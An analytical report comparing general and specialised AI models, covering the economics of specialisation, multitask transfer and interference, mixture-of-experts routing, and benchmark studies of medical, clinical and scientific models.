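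Expertise can also make people less flexible. Teodoridis and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins in which people solved a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The early puzzles could all be solved by the same laborious method, but a later one also had a much simpler solution. Nobody who had done the full series found it, compared with more than 60% of a group that Luchins had warned to be careful. The warning was enough to prevent much of the inflexibility, at least for a habit acquired in a single session.

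### Which causes apply to software

The strongest reason for people to specialise is that everyone has to learn each skill separately, within one working life. Jones points out that people cannot transfer knowledge the way an owner can sell a machine. A million doctors who need to know cardiology must each study it, whereas a developer pays to train a model once and every copy then has the skill. If training costs $500 million and the copies carry out five billion tasks, training adds ten cents to the cost of each task. Adding knowledge raises the training bill, but customers share it. This reason to specialise is therefore much weaker for AI, as is Jones's burden of knowledge.

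Market size still limits how narrowly a model can specialise, but the limit now comes from total demand rather than local demand. A model can answer a question from Lyon and then one from Lima, and its provider can use the same hardware for other work in between. Total demand still has to cover the fixed cost of each specialist. Suppose a specialised model costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, and saves five cents per task compared with a general model. It pays for itself only above four million tasks a year. A law firm with 10,000 contracts a year would do better with the general model, unless the specialist's work is worth at least $20 more per contract.

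Specialising saves an AI model almost none of the time that Adam Smith said workers save by not switching between jobs. A general model can go from a tax return to a discharge summary without travelling or having to remember where it left off. It has to read the relevant documents each time, but a specialised model usually would too.

The finding that specialists gain when a field speeds up is a poor guide to AI, where fast change may favour general models instead. Mathematicians who covered several subjects fell behind partly because reading takes time. The developer of a general model can add new papers from every field to the next round of training, or let the model search for them when it needs them. A specialised model misses these additions until its owner rebuilds it on a newer base.

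Some coordination costs fall when AI systems do the work, but others remain. A company that runs all the models does not have to worry that they will shirk or hold out for a larger share of the revenue. If rival companies run them, vendors face the same problem as lawyers, because a vendor that charges by the token loses income when it refers a question elsewhere. Information can also be lost when one system hands work to another. The evidence from law firms suggests that breadth should be most useful where customers do not know what kind of problem they have, although a broad system could still pass the work to specialists without the customer seeing it. Overall, lower coordination costs should favour finer specialisation, as they do in Becker and Murphy's model, and so work against the effect of cheap copying.

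A large general model usually does more computing for each token than a small specialised one, and the buyer pays for that with every use. This inference cost has no close human equivalent. Breadth takes people extra time mainly while they are learning, and a kidney doctor who has learned Portuguese does not take longer to think about kidneys. Some models reduce the extra cost by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, but a small specialised model may still be cheaper for simple work in very large volumes.

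Specialised data remains scarce because copying a model doesn't create more of it. A liver specialist learns from the many patients other doctors refer, and a hospital's records or a bank's loan history may contain information that no outside developer has seen. As training becomes easier to share, access to data may explain more of the difference between systems. But the data's owner doesn't necessarily need a specialised model, since it can also give a general model the relevant records at the time of use.

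Buyers of software also have to pay for checking its work. Examiners must test every surgeon separately, while a buyer who tests one version of a model learns something about all its copies. But each new version needs testing again, and a general model can attempt far more tasks than anyone can test. A narrower system is easier to test thoroughly. People may also have to check individual pieces of work. If a lawyer who charges $180 an hour spends ten minutes checking each draft, that costs $30 per draft, and saving a few cents on inference hardly matters. The better buy is then whichever system needs less checking, which could be the general or the specialised one.

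The remaining cause is practice. A person who spends an hour on one skill cannot spend that hour on another, but a developer can buy more computing, so training a model on law need not reduce its training in medicine. However, both skills have to fit into the same limited set of weights, and learning one can improve or damage the other. If damage is common, specialised models should be better as well as cheaper. If improvement is more common, a model trained on many fields could be better in each of them than a model trained on that field alone.

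## How training on many tasks helps or hurts each one

Researchers understand fairly well how learning one skill can improve or damage another in the same model. They have measured the size of these effects in far fewer cases, most thoroughly for languages.

### Shared features, conflicting gradients and limited room

Transfer occurs when two tasks need the same intermediate skill. A contract that excludes liability for fire and a medical note that rules out pneumonia both require a reader to handle negation. A network that learns to detect negation in contracts can use the same internal pattern, called a feature, when it reads medical notes.

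Interference occurs when two tasks pull the same weights in different directions. For each task, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the error would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then moves the weights the opposite way. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for tasks A and B, a small step of size η taken for A changes the error on B by roughly

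−η(g_A · g_B),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If g_A · g_B is positive, the step for A also helps B. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step makes B worse.

In a network with only two weights, the gradients for tasks A and B might be g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (1, −3). Then g_A · g_B = 2 − 3 = −1, a mild conflict. If the algorithm trains on both tasks at once by adding the gradients, the error on A falls at a rate of 4 and the error on B at a rate of 9, compared with 5 and 10 when training on each task alone. Both tasks still improve, but more slowly. A stronger conflict could make performance on one of them worse.

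A conflict between two tasks at one training step need not do lasting harm, because training can often find a setting that suits both if the network has spare weights. Lasting harm is more likely when weights are scarce, but networks can also hold more than their size suggests. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the theory of superposition, on which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting several features share the same ones. Two features can share neurons with little interference if they rarely occur in the same input. A feature for tax relief and a feature for enzymes should therefore interfere very little, even though learning one does not help the network learn the other.

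### Measurements across languages

Languages are a convenient test because developers can add them one at a time and measure each the same way. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights.

Longpre and colleagues measure transfer by comparing a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. Suppose a Spanish model reaches a certain error after 42 billion tokens. If a half-Spanish, half-Catalan model needs 84 billion tokens to do equally well on Spanish, both models have trained on the same amount of Spanish, so the Catalan made no difference. The Catalan helped if the mixed model needs fewer tokens, and interfered if it needs more. The researchers measured 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 grid from other training results.

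Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped one another. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Negative scores indicate interference, so when two languages split a model's training equally, the second generally hurt more than it helped. Across all pairs, however, how much language A helped B had almost no relation to how much B helped A.

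Models with many languages did better than these pairs might suggest. The study fits the error on each language to the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ ÷ N^α + B·K^ψ ÷ D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of weights, D the number of tokens per language, and L∞ the error that would remain however large the model and its data. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The estimate for φ is 0.11, which means that extra languages take up room in the model. The estimate for ψ is −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because the others help.

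To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so it rises 3.84 times. Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times as much compute as training one of them. The broad model therefore takes about 4% less compute to train than the four separate models, but about 40% more to process each token, because an ordinary network uses all its weights for every token.

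That calculation holds quality constant. If the developer instead keeps the same languages and makes the model bigger, covering many languages reduces quality less, which favours general models as they grow. But languages are only a rough guide to professional fields. English and French texts describe much the same world, which should help transfer, while law and medicine share a vocabulary and grammar but fewer facts.

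Longpre and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a multilingual model with training from scratch as ways to build a model for one language. With 2-billion-weight models, fine-tuning was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The crossover would presumably come later with a better base model. Most firms have far less text of their own than that, so this result suggests they should start with a general model even if they want a narrow one.

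### Are mixture-of-experts models specialised inside?

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Such a model can use as little as 2–15% of its weights per token. Intern-S1-Pro, a science-focused model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a trillion weights and uses about 22 billion of them per token (*Intern-S1-Pro*, 2026). This makes a broad model much cheaper to run, although its operator still needs enough memory for all its weights.

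Researchers have mostly failed to find experts in mixture-of-experts models that specialise in a whole field, such as medicine or law. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each one to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one field, its features should all fall into one group. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so each expert's features had some themes in common, but each expert still handled many unrelated small topics.

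Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference. Developers also usually train the router to spread work evenly, so that no expert sits idle. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, the router has to send medical tokens to many different experts.

Models differ in how far different fields use different experts. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a scale where 0 means that two fields use experts in the same proportions. For medicine, Qwen3-235B scored 0.58, GLM-4.6 0.39 and DeepSeek-R1 0.31. The size of the experts may matter too, since *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found clear specialities in very small experts. Experts have to differ somehow, because identical ones would waste weights. But as *The Myth of Expert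 Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues, nothing makes their differences match human categories unless developers train for that.

Mixture-of-experts is therefore mainly a way to make one general model cheaper. The experts do specialise, but usually not by field, such as medicine or law, so a buyer could not expect to get a good medical model by extracting a few of them. The main economic effect is to weaken the cost advantage of small specialised models.

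### The argument that specialisation wins

Goldfeder and colleagues believe that specialists will stay ahead as AI improves. They give four main reasons:

1. By the No Free Lunch theorem, no single learning method is best for every problem.
2. Resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks can do better at them than one that spreads its effort over many.
3. Tasks compete for room in the network and produce conflicting gradients.
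4. AlphaFold, built specifically to predict protein structures, achieved dramatic gains by concentrating on one scientific problem.

They conclude that any advance in AI should help a specialised system more than a general one, because the specialised system can apply all of it to a single task. They sum this up by saying that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry.

**No Free Lunch.** Suppose a model has to label three new emails as spam or not spam, and all eight possible sets of correct answers are equally likely. Whatever the model predicts, it will get 1.5 right on average. In 1996, David Wolpert proved more generally that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learning method is right half the time on examples it has not seen. The result depends on treating all problems as equally likely. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*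 (2011) points out, this assumption means that training data provide no evidence about new cases, so a model specialised in spam would do no better than any other model.

Real data has much more structure than random data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. At most about one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. The researchers also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even in fields far from the ones they were designed for. In one experiment, they turned tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure,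 the networks learned patterns that carried over to new examples.

The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a system that is best at everything, and Goldfeder and colleagues use this to argue against some definitions of artificial general intelligence. The theorem has little bearing on whether one model can be best at the few thousand tasks that people pay for. Goldblum and colleagues do not settle that question either, because one method can do well on many real problems and still perform worse than a specialist on each.

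Goldfeder and colleagues observe that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. But the number of useful tasks is finite, and general and specialist developers rarely have equal budgets. Suppose a general developer spends $1 billion evenly on 1,000 fields, while a specialist spends $5 million on one of them. The general developer spends only $1 million directly on that field, but it still does better there if transfer from the other $999 million is worth more than $4 million to the field, or about 0.4 cents per dollar. If training on the other fields does more harm than good in this one, the specialist does better.

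The premise is sound when budgets are equal and training on one task does little to improve performance on others. It is weaker when a general developer has far more customers and can therefore spend far more. Many specialised systems also start from a general base model, so the choice is rarely between purely specialised and purely general training.

The language experiments confirm that interference occurs, but also that it is weaker in larger models. Scientific data may be harder to combine with ordinary text. The developers of Intern-S1-Pro tried to reduce interference by rewriting tables as prose, varying the wording of repetitive material, and putting different instructions in front of scientific and general examples so that the model would treat them separately. These steps suggest that interference was a practical problem, and that engineers can reduce it without building separate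 models.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a specialised system can do extraordinarily well. Supporting the claim that training on more tasks would have hurt it would require a comparison with a broader model that had the same protein data, computing and design effort. A general model can also use a specialised system as a tool, so AlphaFold's success need not put general models at a disadvantage.

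Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing inputs to separate parts. That exception makes their prediction hard to test, because they could attribute any general model's success to specialisation inside it. They cite mixture-of-experts models as an acknowledgement that specialisation is necessary, but the evidence on routing only modestly supports this reading, since the experts mostly do not correspond to fields. Even if a general model did specialise internally, a hospital choosing what to buy would still be considering a single general model.

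### Hassabis's reply

The paper continues a public dispute between Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. LeCun had called general intelligence an illusion, arguing that humans seem general only because we do not notice what we are bad at. We are terrible at chess, for instance, compared with computers. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (December 2025). He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it has to learn, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this sense, he wrote, human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation.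 He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, it has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

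Both sides therefore agree that finite systems must favour some problems over others. They disagree mostly about whether a system that can learn a very wide range of useful things should be called "general". Hassabis's argument relies on unlimited time and memory, so it does not help a buyer with a limited budget. But the reply to it does not show that a model trained on both law and medicine is worse at law than one trained on law alone.

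The alternative goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also less narrow than their slogan suggests. They want systems that learn new tasks quickly, which they think requires generic knowledge acquired from large amounts of unlabelled data. A specialist made this way would be built on a general model.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws another argument for general models from the history of AI. He argues that general methods that use more computing have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge of a field. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened about twenty years later in Go, where programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical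 methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing power. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving almost without limit as computing power grows.

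Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but distinguish between building knowledge of a field into a model and focusing the model's training on that field. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model will still benefit from training on proteins specifically.

Sutton's bitter lesson is about how to build a system, so it doesn't imply that a broad system will beat a narrow one. One of his own examples, the 1997 chess computer, used general methods and special hardware, and it could only play chess. General methods may still weaken some specialists indirectly. A company whose advantage lies in hand-written legal rules or medical decision trees should expect to lose it, while a company with data that nobody else has is in a better position, because learning methods need data.

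### A general model against a biology model

*Intern-S1-Pro* makes a comparison that comes fairly close to the test AlphaFold cannot provide. It compares the trillion-weight model, trained on general subjects and more than 100 kinds of scientific task together, with a model trained specifically on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. Both used the same underlying biological data, and the general model scored higher on 17 of 21 tasks.

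| Task | Biology model | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| RNA–protein interaction | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Type of non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

Fluorescence is an outlier because the biology model scored only 2.57, which means it had learned almost nothing useful about the task. A better specialist could presumably close much of the gap with the general model. Without fluorescence, the general model's average lead falls from about 13 points to 10, which is still large. But the specialist led by more than 15 points on two tasks, so the general model did not gain all of the specialist's abilities.

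The developers see the result as evidence that general and specialised abilities strengthen each other, but the models' difference in size is an obvious alternative explanation. He, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Biology-Instructions*, built the biology model from Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with 8 billion weights. Intern-S1-Pro has 125 times as many, and uses almost three times as many on each token. A trillion-weight model trained further on biology alone might have beaten both. The data also differed slightly, because Shanghai AI Laboratory rewrote them in more fluent prose for its own model. He, Ren and colleagues also trained the biology model by adjusting only a relatively small set of added weights, which may have limited what it could learn.

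Comparing a specialised model with a much larger general one gives little evidence about transfer between tasks, because the models differ in size as well as breadth. It does show that the specialised model can lose when the general one has the same data. A test of breadth alone would start with two copies of the same large base model, then train one only on biology and the other on the same biological data plus everything else. For a buyer, however, size is part of what generality offers, because a developer with customers in a hundred fields can afford a trillion weights, while one that serves only molecular biologists probably can't.

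The training data made a large difference. On the same biological tasks, the small biology model scored 39.24, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, general models without this dedicated training, averaged 10.2 and 12.0. Both broad and narrow models trained on the right data beat the leading general models of the time.

### Do scores on different tests rise together?

If transfer between tasks were always strong, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on others. The results in *Intern-S1-Pro* fit this pattern for some tests but not others.

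| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Intern-S1-Pro | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 90.0 |
| Olympiad maths (IMO-Answer-Bench) | 86.3 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 87.7 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Questions about images in many subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 79.5 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Finding objects in photographs (RefCOCO) | 54.9 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
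| Biological sequences | 10.2 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 52.5 | 6.2 |

On the first four tests the models finish in nearly the same order, with Intern-S1-Pro fourth and Qwen3-VL last every time, so the maths scores predict the programming scores quite well. But the order almost reverses for finding objects in photographs, and the biology scores depend mostly on which models were trained for the tasks. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate of the correlation, but He and colleagues found something similar with earlier models. GPT-4o did no better on biological sequences than the smaller GPT-4o-mini or open-weight models of about 8 billion weights, though their language abilities differed widely. Nearly all of these models performed close to chance.

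Even a strong correlation between scores on different tasks would not prove that training on one helps with another. Developers with more money can buy better data for both maths and programming, and both scores will rise even if neither kind of training helps the other. Developers also know which tests their customers look at and can prepare for all of them. So correlated scores are poor evidence that a model will improve on a task nobody trained it for, such as applying a hospital's own coding scheme.

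The correlation also doesn't show that general models are catching up with specialists, since specialists built on them may improve just as much. To find out whether maths training helps with programming, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, replacing the maths with other text for one of them, and see whether that model scores lower on programming.

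## General models against specialists in medicine, science and education

Few published comparisons start from two copies of the same model, which would be the cleanest test of specialisation. Most compare existing models, so their results depend heavily on which general model the researchers choose.

Comparing a specialised model with its own base model shows whether the extra training helped. Comparing it with a different general model of about the same size shows which one a hospital should run if its hardware can't hold anything bigger. Comparing it with the best general model on sale shows which gives the best answers at any price. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on medical tests in *Medmarks*. In their results, Google's medical model MedGemma 27B beats its base model but loses the other two comparisons. The win rates below come from 19 tests whose answers a program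 can check. A win rate measures how often a model beats the others, as a weighted average across the tests.

| General model | Relation to MedGemma 27B | General model's win rate | MedGemma 27B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Its base model | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Similar size | 55.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Best model tested | 66.3% | 50.2% |

One researcher could therefore report that medical training improves models, and another that general models beat medical ones, and both could be right about MedGemma. Researchers who test fine-tuned legal models face the same choice of which model to compare them with.

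### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to change a model's weights for medicine. Developers can continue pretraining on medical text, fine-tune on worked answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Worked answers from doctors are expensive, so many developers collect them from a stronger general model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, and train the medical model to imitate the general model's reasoning. A medical model made this way depends on general models for both its base and its training examples.

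Warner and colleagues compared several recent medical models with the models they came from. These are the results on the checkable tests:

| Medical model | Base model | Base model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 51.7% | 55.2% |
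| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking | 60.3% | 59.8% |

The medical model did better in four of the five pairs, by between 3 and 6 points, but two of those gains are weak evidence that medical training helps. Baichuan-M2, unlike its base model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which usually raises scores in any subject. For AntAngelMed, Warner and colleagues also give a second pair of win rates, 48.7% for the base model and 48.9% for the medical model, which would make the gain negligible.

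The weakest base model gained the most from medical training, and the strongest gained nothing. Five pairs from three developers are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is plausible because a strong general model may already have learned much of what medical training adds.

Baichuan-M3 is the most informative case because its base was one of the best open-weight models in the study. The two models scored about the same on the checkable tests. On open-ended tests, such as answering patients' questions or explaining a diagnosis, Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 51.6% for its base. It was also noticeably cheaper to run on the checkable tests, because its base writes much more reasoning for each answer. Medical training can therefore make a model better value for money even when it doesn't change its accuracy.

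Warner and colleagues left out older medical models, which they considered severely outdated and built on outdated base models. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to find out what medical training can achieve now. But a hospital that bought a medical model two years ago may still be using one of the excluded models.

In one case, breadth seems to have done harm. Qwen3 VL 30B-A3B, which handles images as well as text, did worse on the medical tests than the text-only Qwen3 30B-A3B. The tests contained no images, so the extra ability could not help. This looks like interference, although this is only one pair of models and more careful training might have avoided the loss.

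### Medical models against stronger general models

Small specialised models could once beat much larger general ones. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), models with only 345 million weights, trained on clinical notes, substantially outperformed general models that worked from instructions and a few examples. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models beat general open-weight models of the same size on clinical reasoning, but GPT-4 beat them all. GPT-4 was still far behind on some narrow tasks, such as picking out disease names in text, where it scored 71.3 out of 100 and the best existing system, presumably trained for the purpose, scored 90.

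By early 2026 the best general models were well ahead of medical models on at least one hard test. *LiveMedBench* collects new cases every week from online communities where verified doctors answer questions, and marks models' answers against checklists based on the doctors' advice. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. gpt-oss-120b, a general model about half the size of Baichuan-M3, scored 25.0%.

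MedGemma 27B, a medical model, scored only 5.9% in *LiveMedBench*, which treats this as a good result for a small model because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only slightly higher, at 6.4%. But Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many weights, scored 15.4%. This weakens the claim that medical models do well for their size.

GPT-5.2's lead may come partly from biased marking, since the marker was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. OpenAI's two best models scored about 10 points or more above every other developer's models. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 18.3%, though it had the highest win rate on Warner and colleagues' checkable tests. It also fell to eighth of twelve on their open-ended tests, where one of the two judges was usually an OpenAI model. But GPT-4.1 marked against a checklist, which leaves less room for bias than judging by overall impression, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole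 gap.

The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, also beats some leading general ones. It came third on Warner and colleagues' open-ended tests, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 but ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. MedGemma's position varies even more. In *BRIDGE* (2025), which tests models on text from real clinical practice, medical models as a group were no better than general ones, but MedGemma 27B came 14th of 95 and beat several larger general models. Apparently, a model can process hospital records well and still advise patients poorly.

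A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may not save money. Assuming a high-end chip costs $2 an hour, Warner and colleagues estimated that GLM-4.7, the best open-weight general model they tested, cost more per question than GPT-5.1. GLM-4.7 wrote more than five times as many tokens as the leading OpenAI models. The researchers did not tune every open-weight model for speed, so a careful operator might run them at lower cost.

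### Two studies of clinical tools with opposite results

Doctors mostly use finished products rather than bare models. Vishwanath and colleagues compared two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (final version in *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The general models did better on MedQA, on HealthBench (OpenAI's set of health conversations) and on real questions from physicians.

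A panel of three AI models marked the benchmark answers. Spichak reports that peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the answers to the benchmark questions, which could bias the marking in their favour. The researchers added 100 real clinical questions in response. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed found this the most convincing part of the study, though one, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought such ratings would favour the more fluent and conversational general models.

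OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Co-author Eric Oermann stood by the results and said that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody else could reproduce the result. The researchers had published examples of the 100 questions but not the full set.

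Later that month, physicians in another study preferred OpenEvidence. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. A physician in the relevant speciality saw two unlabelled answers side by side and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or called them equal. The study included 149 physicians, who made 1,156 comparisons.

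The table gives each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons, for physicians who saw the answers without citations.

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
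| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The 24.7-point margin on accuracy is the share of comparisons in which physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate, minus the share in which they judged the other model more accurate. It does not mean that OpenEvidence was right 24.7% more often. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%. They saw no difference in the remaining 40%. If only answers rated "much better" count as wins, OpenEvidence's margin on accuracy falls to 9.6 points.

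OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the researchers works for the company. One of them did all the statistical analysis without knowing which system was which, and the team has published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions protect the analysis, but they cannot correct for the choice of questions or for who replied. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey.

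About half of the physicians who rated answers had OpenEvidence accounts. They favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among the other physicians, so familiarity explains some of its lead but not most of it. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only modestly. Averages over many comparisons can still be reliable, but a single rating is weak evidence about which answer is more accurate.

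In each study, the source of the questions also favoured the winning side. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, and they report that Vishwanath and colleagues took theirs from a version of ChatGPT used within an institution. Doctors probably send different questions to different tools, and each company has presumably tuned its product for what its own users ask.

This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues found the general models ahead on it, while the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study, who judged answers to 187 of its questions, preferred OpenEvidence by 14.1 points on accuracy. Much of the disagreement may come from the marking, since Vishwanath and colleagues had AI models apply a scoring guide to each HealthBench answer, while Feng and colleagues had specialists compare two answers. The systems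 had also changed between the studies.

Feng and colleagues asked the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, to test how much AI marking affects the results. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and usefulness. The AI judges' rankings of all four systems often differed a good deal from the physicians', although they generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. These results are a reason to distrust AI marking in general, but they don't show that AI judges always favour general models over a clinical tool.

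Feng and colleagues also compared OpenEvidence, a product designed for doctors, with general models that had web search but very little instruction about how to answer a doctor. They acknowledge that better instructions might have improved the general models. Their result is good evidence that OpenEvidence beats a general model used with little preparation, but weaker evidence about how a general model would perform in a well-designed clinical workspace.

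Smaller studies are inconclusive. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, and the top two were OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant. None of these comparisons measured whether patients did better. Ghassemi told Spichak there is not enough evidence to claim that any of the systems will improve patients' outcomes.

### How the ranking changes with the task

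*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the ranking of general and medical systems can depend on what a question contains. The study tested eight general models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, on three kinds of task in Chinese. The first asked for facts from medical guidelines. The second described a case and asked a specific question about it. The third provided a full laboratory report and required the model to identify the problem itself.

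| Task | Best general model's score | Baichuan-M4 | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated clinical question | 0.453 | 0.658 | 0.363 |
| Laboratory report, problem not stated | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| All tasks together | 0.446 | 0.563 | 0.449 |

Each score is the share of available points that a model earned, and an answer with a serious safety error earns no points. The guideline questions were useless for ranking the models because every model answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 correctly.

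The two medical systems came first and second overall, but OpenEvidence led the best general model, Kimi-K3, by only 0.003. OpenEvidence ranked seventh of ten when the question was explicit and first when it had to find the problem itself.

The scoring may have favoured medical systems. Many points required the model to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case. A general model could reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. But OpenEvidence also did best at applying medical evidence to the particular patient, earning 0.702 of the points compared with an average of 0.366, so citations alone do not explain its result. Zhao and colleagues did not give the general models a retrieval system, and they used OpenEvidence through its website, where conditions may have differed. They conclude that their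 results do not resolve the dispute.

### Science

In the sciences, the available evidence favours general models, but it covers few specialists. For *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions about chemistry, biology and materials science that depend on images from real research, such as spectra, gels and microscope pictures. The 24 general models answered an average of 37.3% correctly, while the four science models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9%.

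All four science models belong to the Intern family, because few others can handle both science and images. Their average therefore reflects that family as much as specialisation. One of the four, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0% and beat several general models. Han and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the general models in the comparison. They caution that the comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in size or training.

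One of the four, Intern-S1-Pro, counts as a specialist here, although its developers treated it as the general model when they compared it with a small biology model. It has a trillion weights, so small size isn't always what holds specialists back.

The errors suggest another explanation. In a typical model, about a third of the mistakes came from reading figures imprecisely, such as misjudging a value on a curve, and about a fifth came from relying on familiar knowledge instead of the image. More training on scientific text would do little to reduce the first kind of error and could make the second more common. Developers of general models have many customers who need models to read charts and photographs, so they have more reason to invest in that ability.

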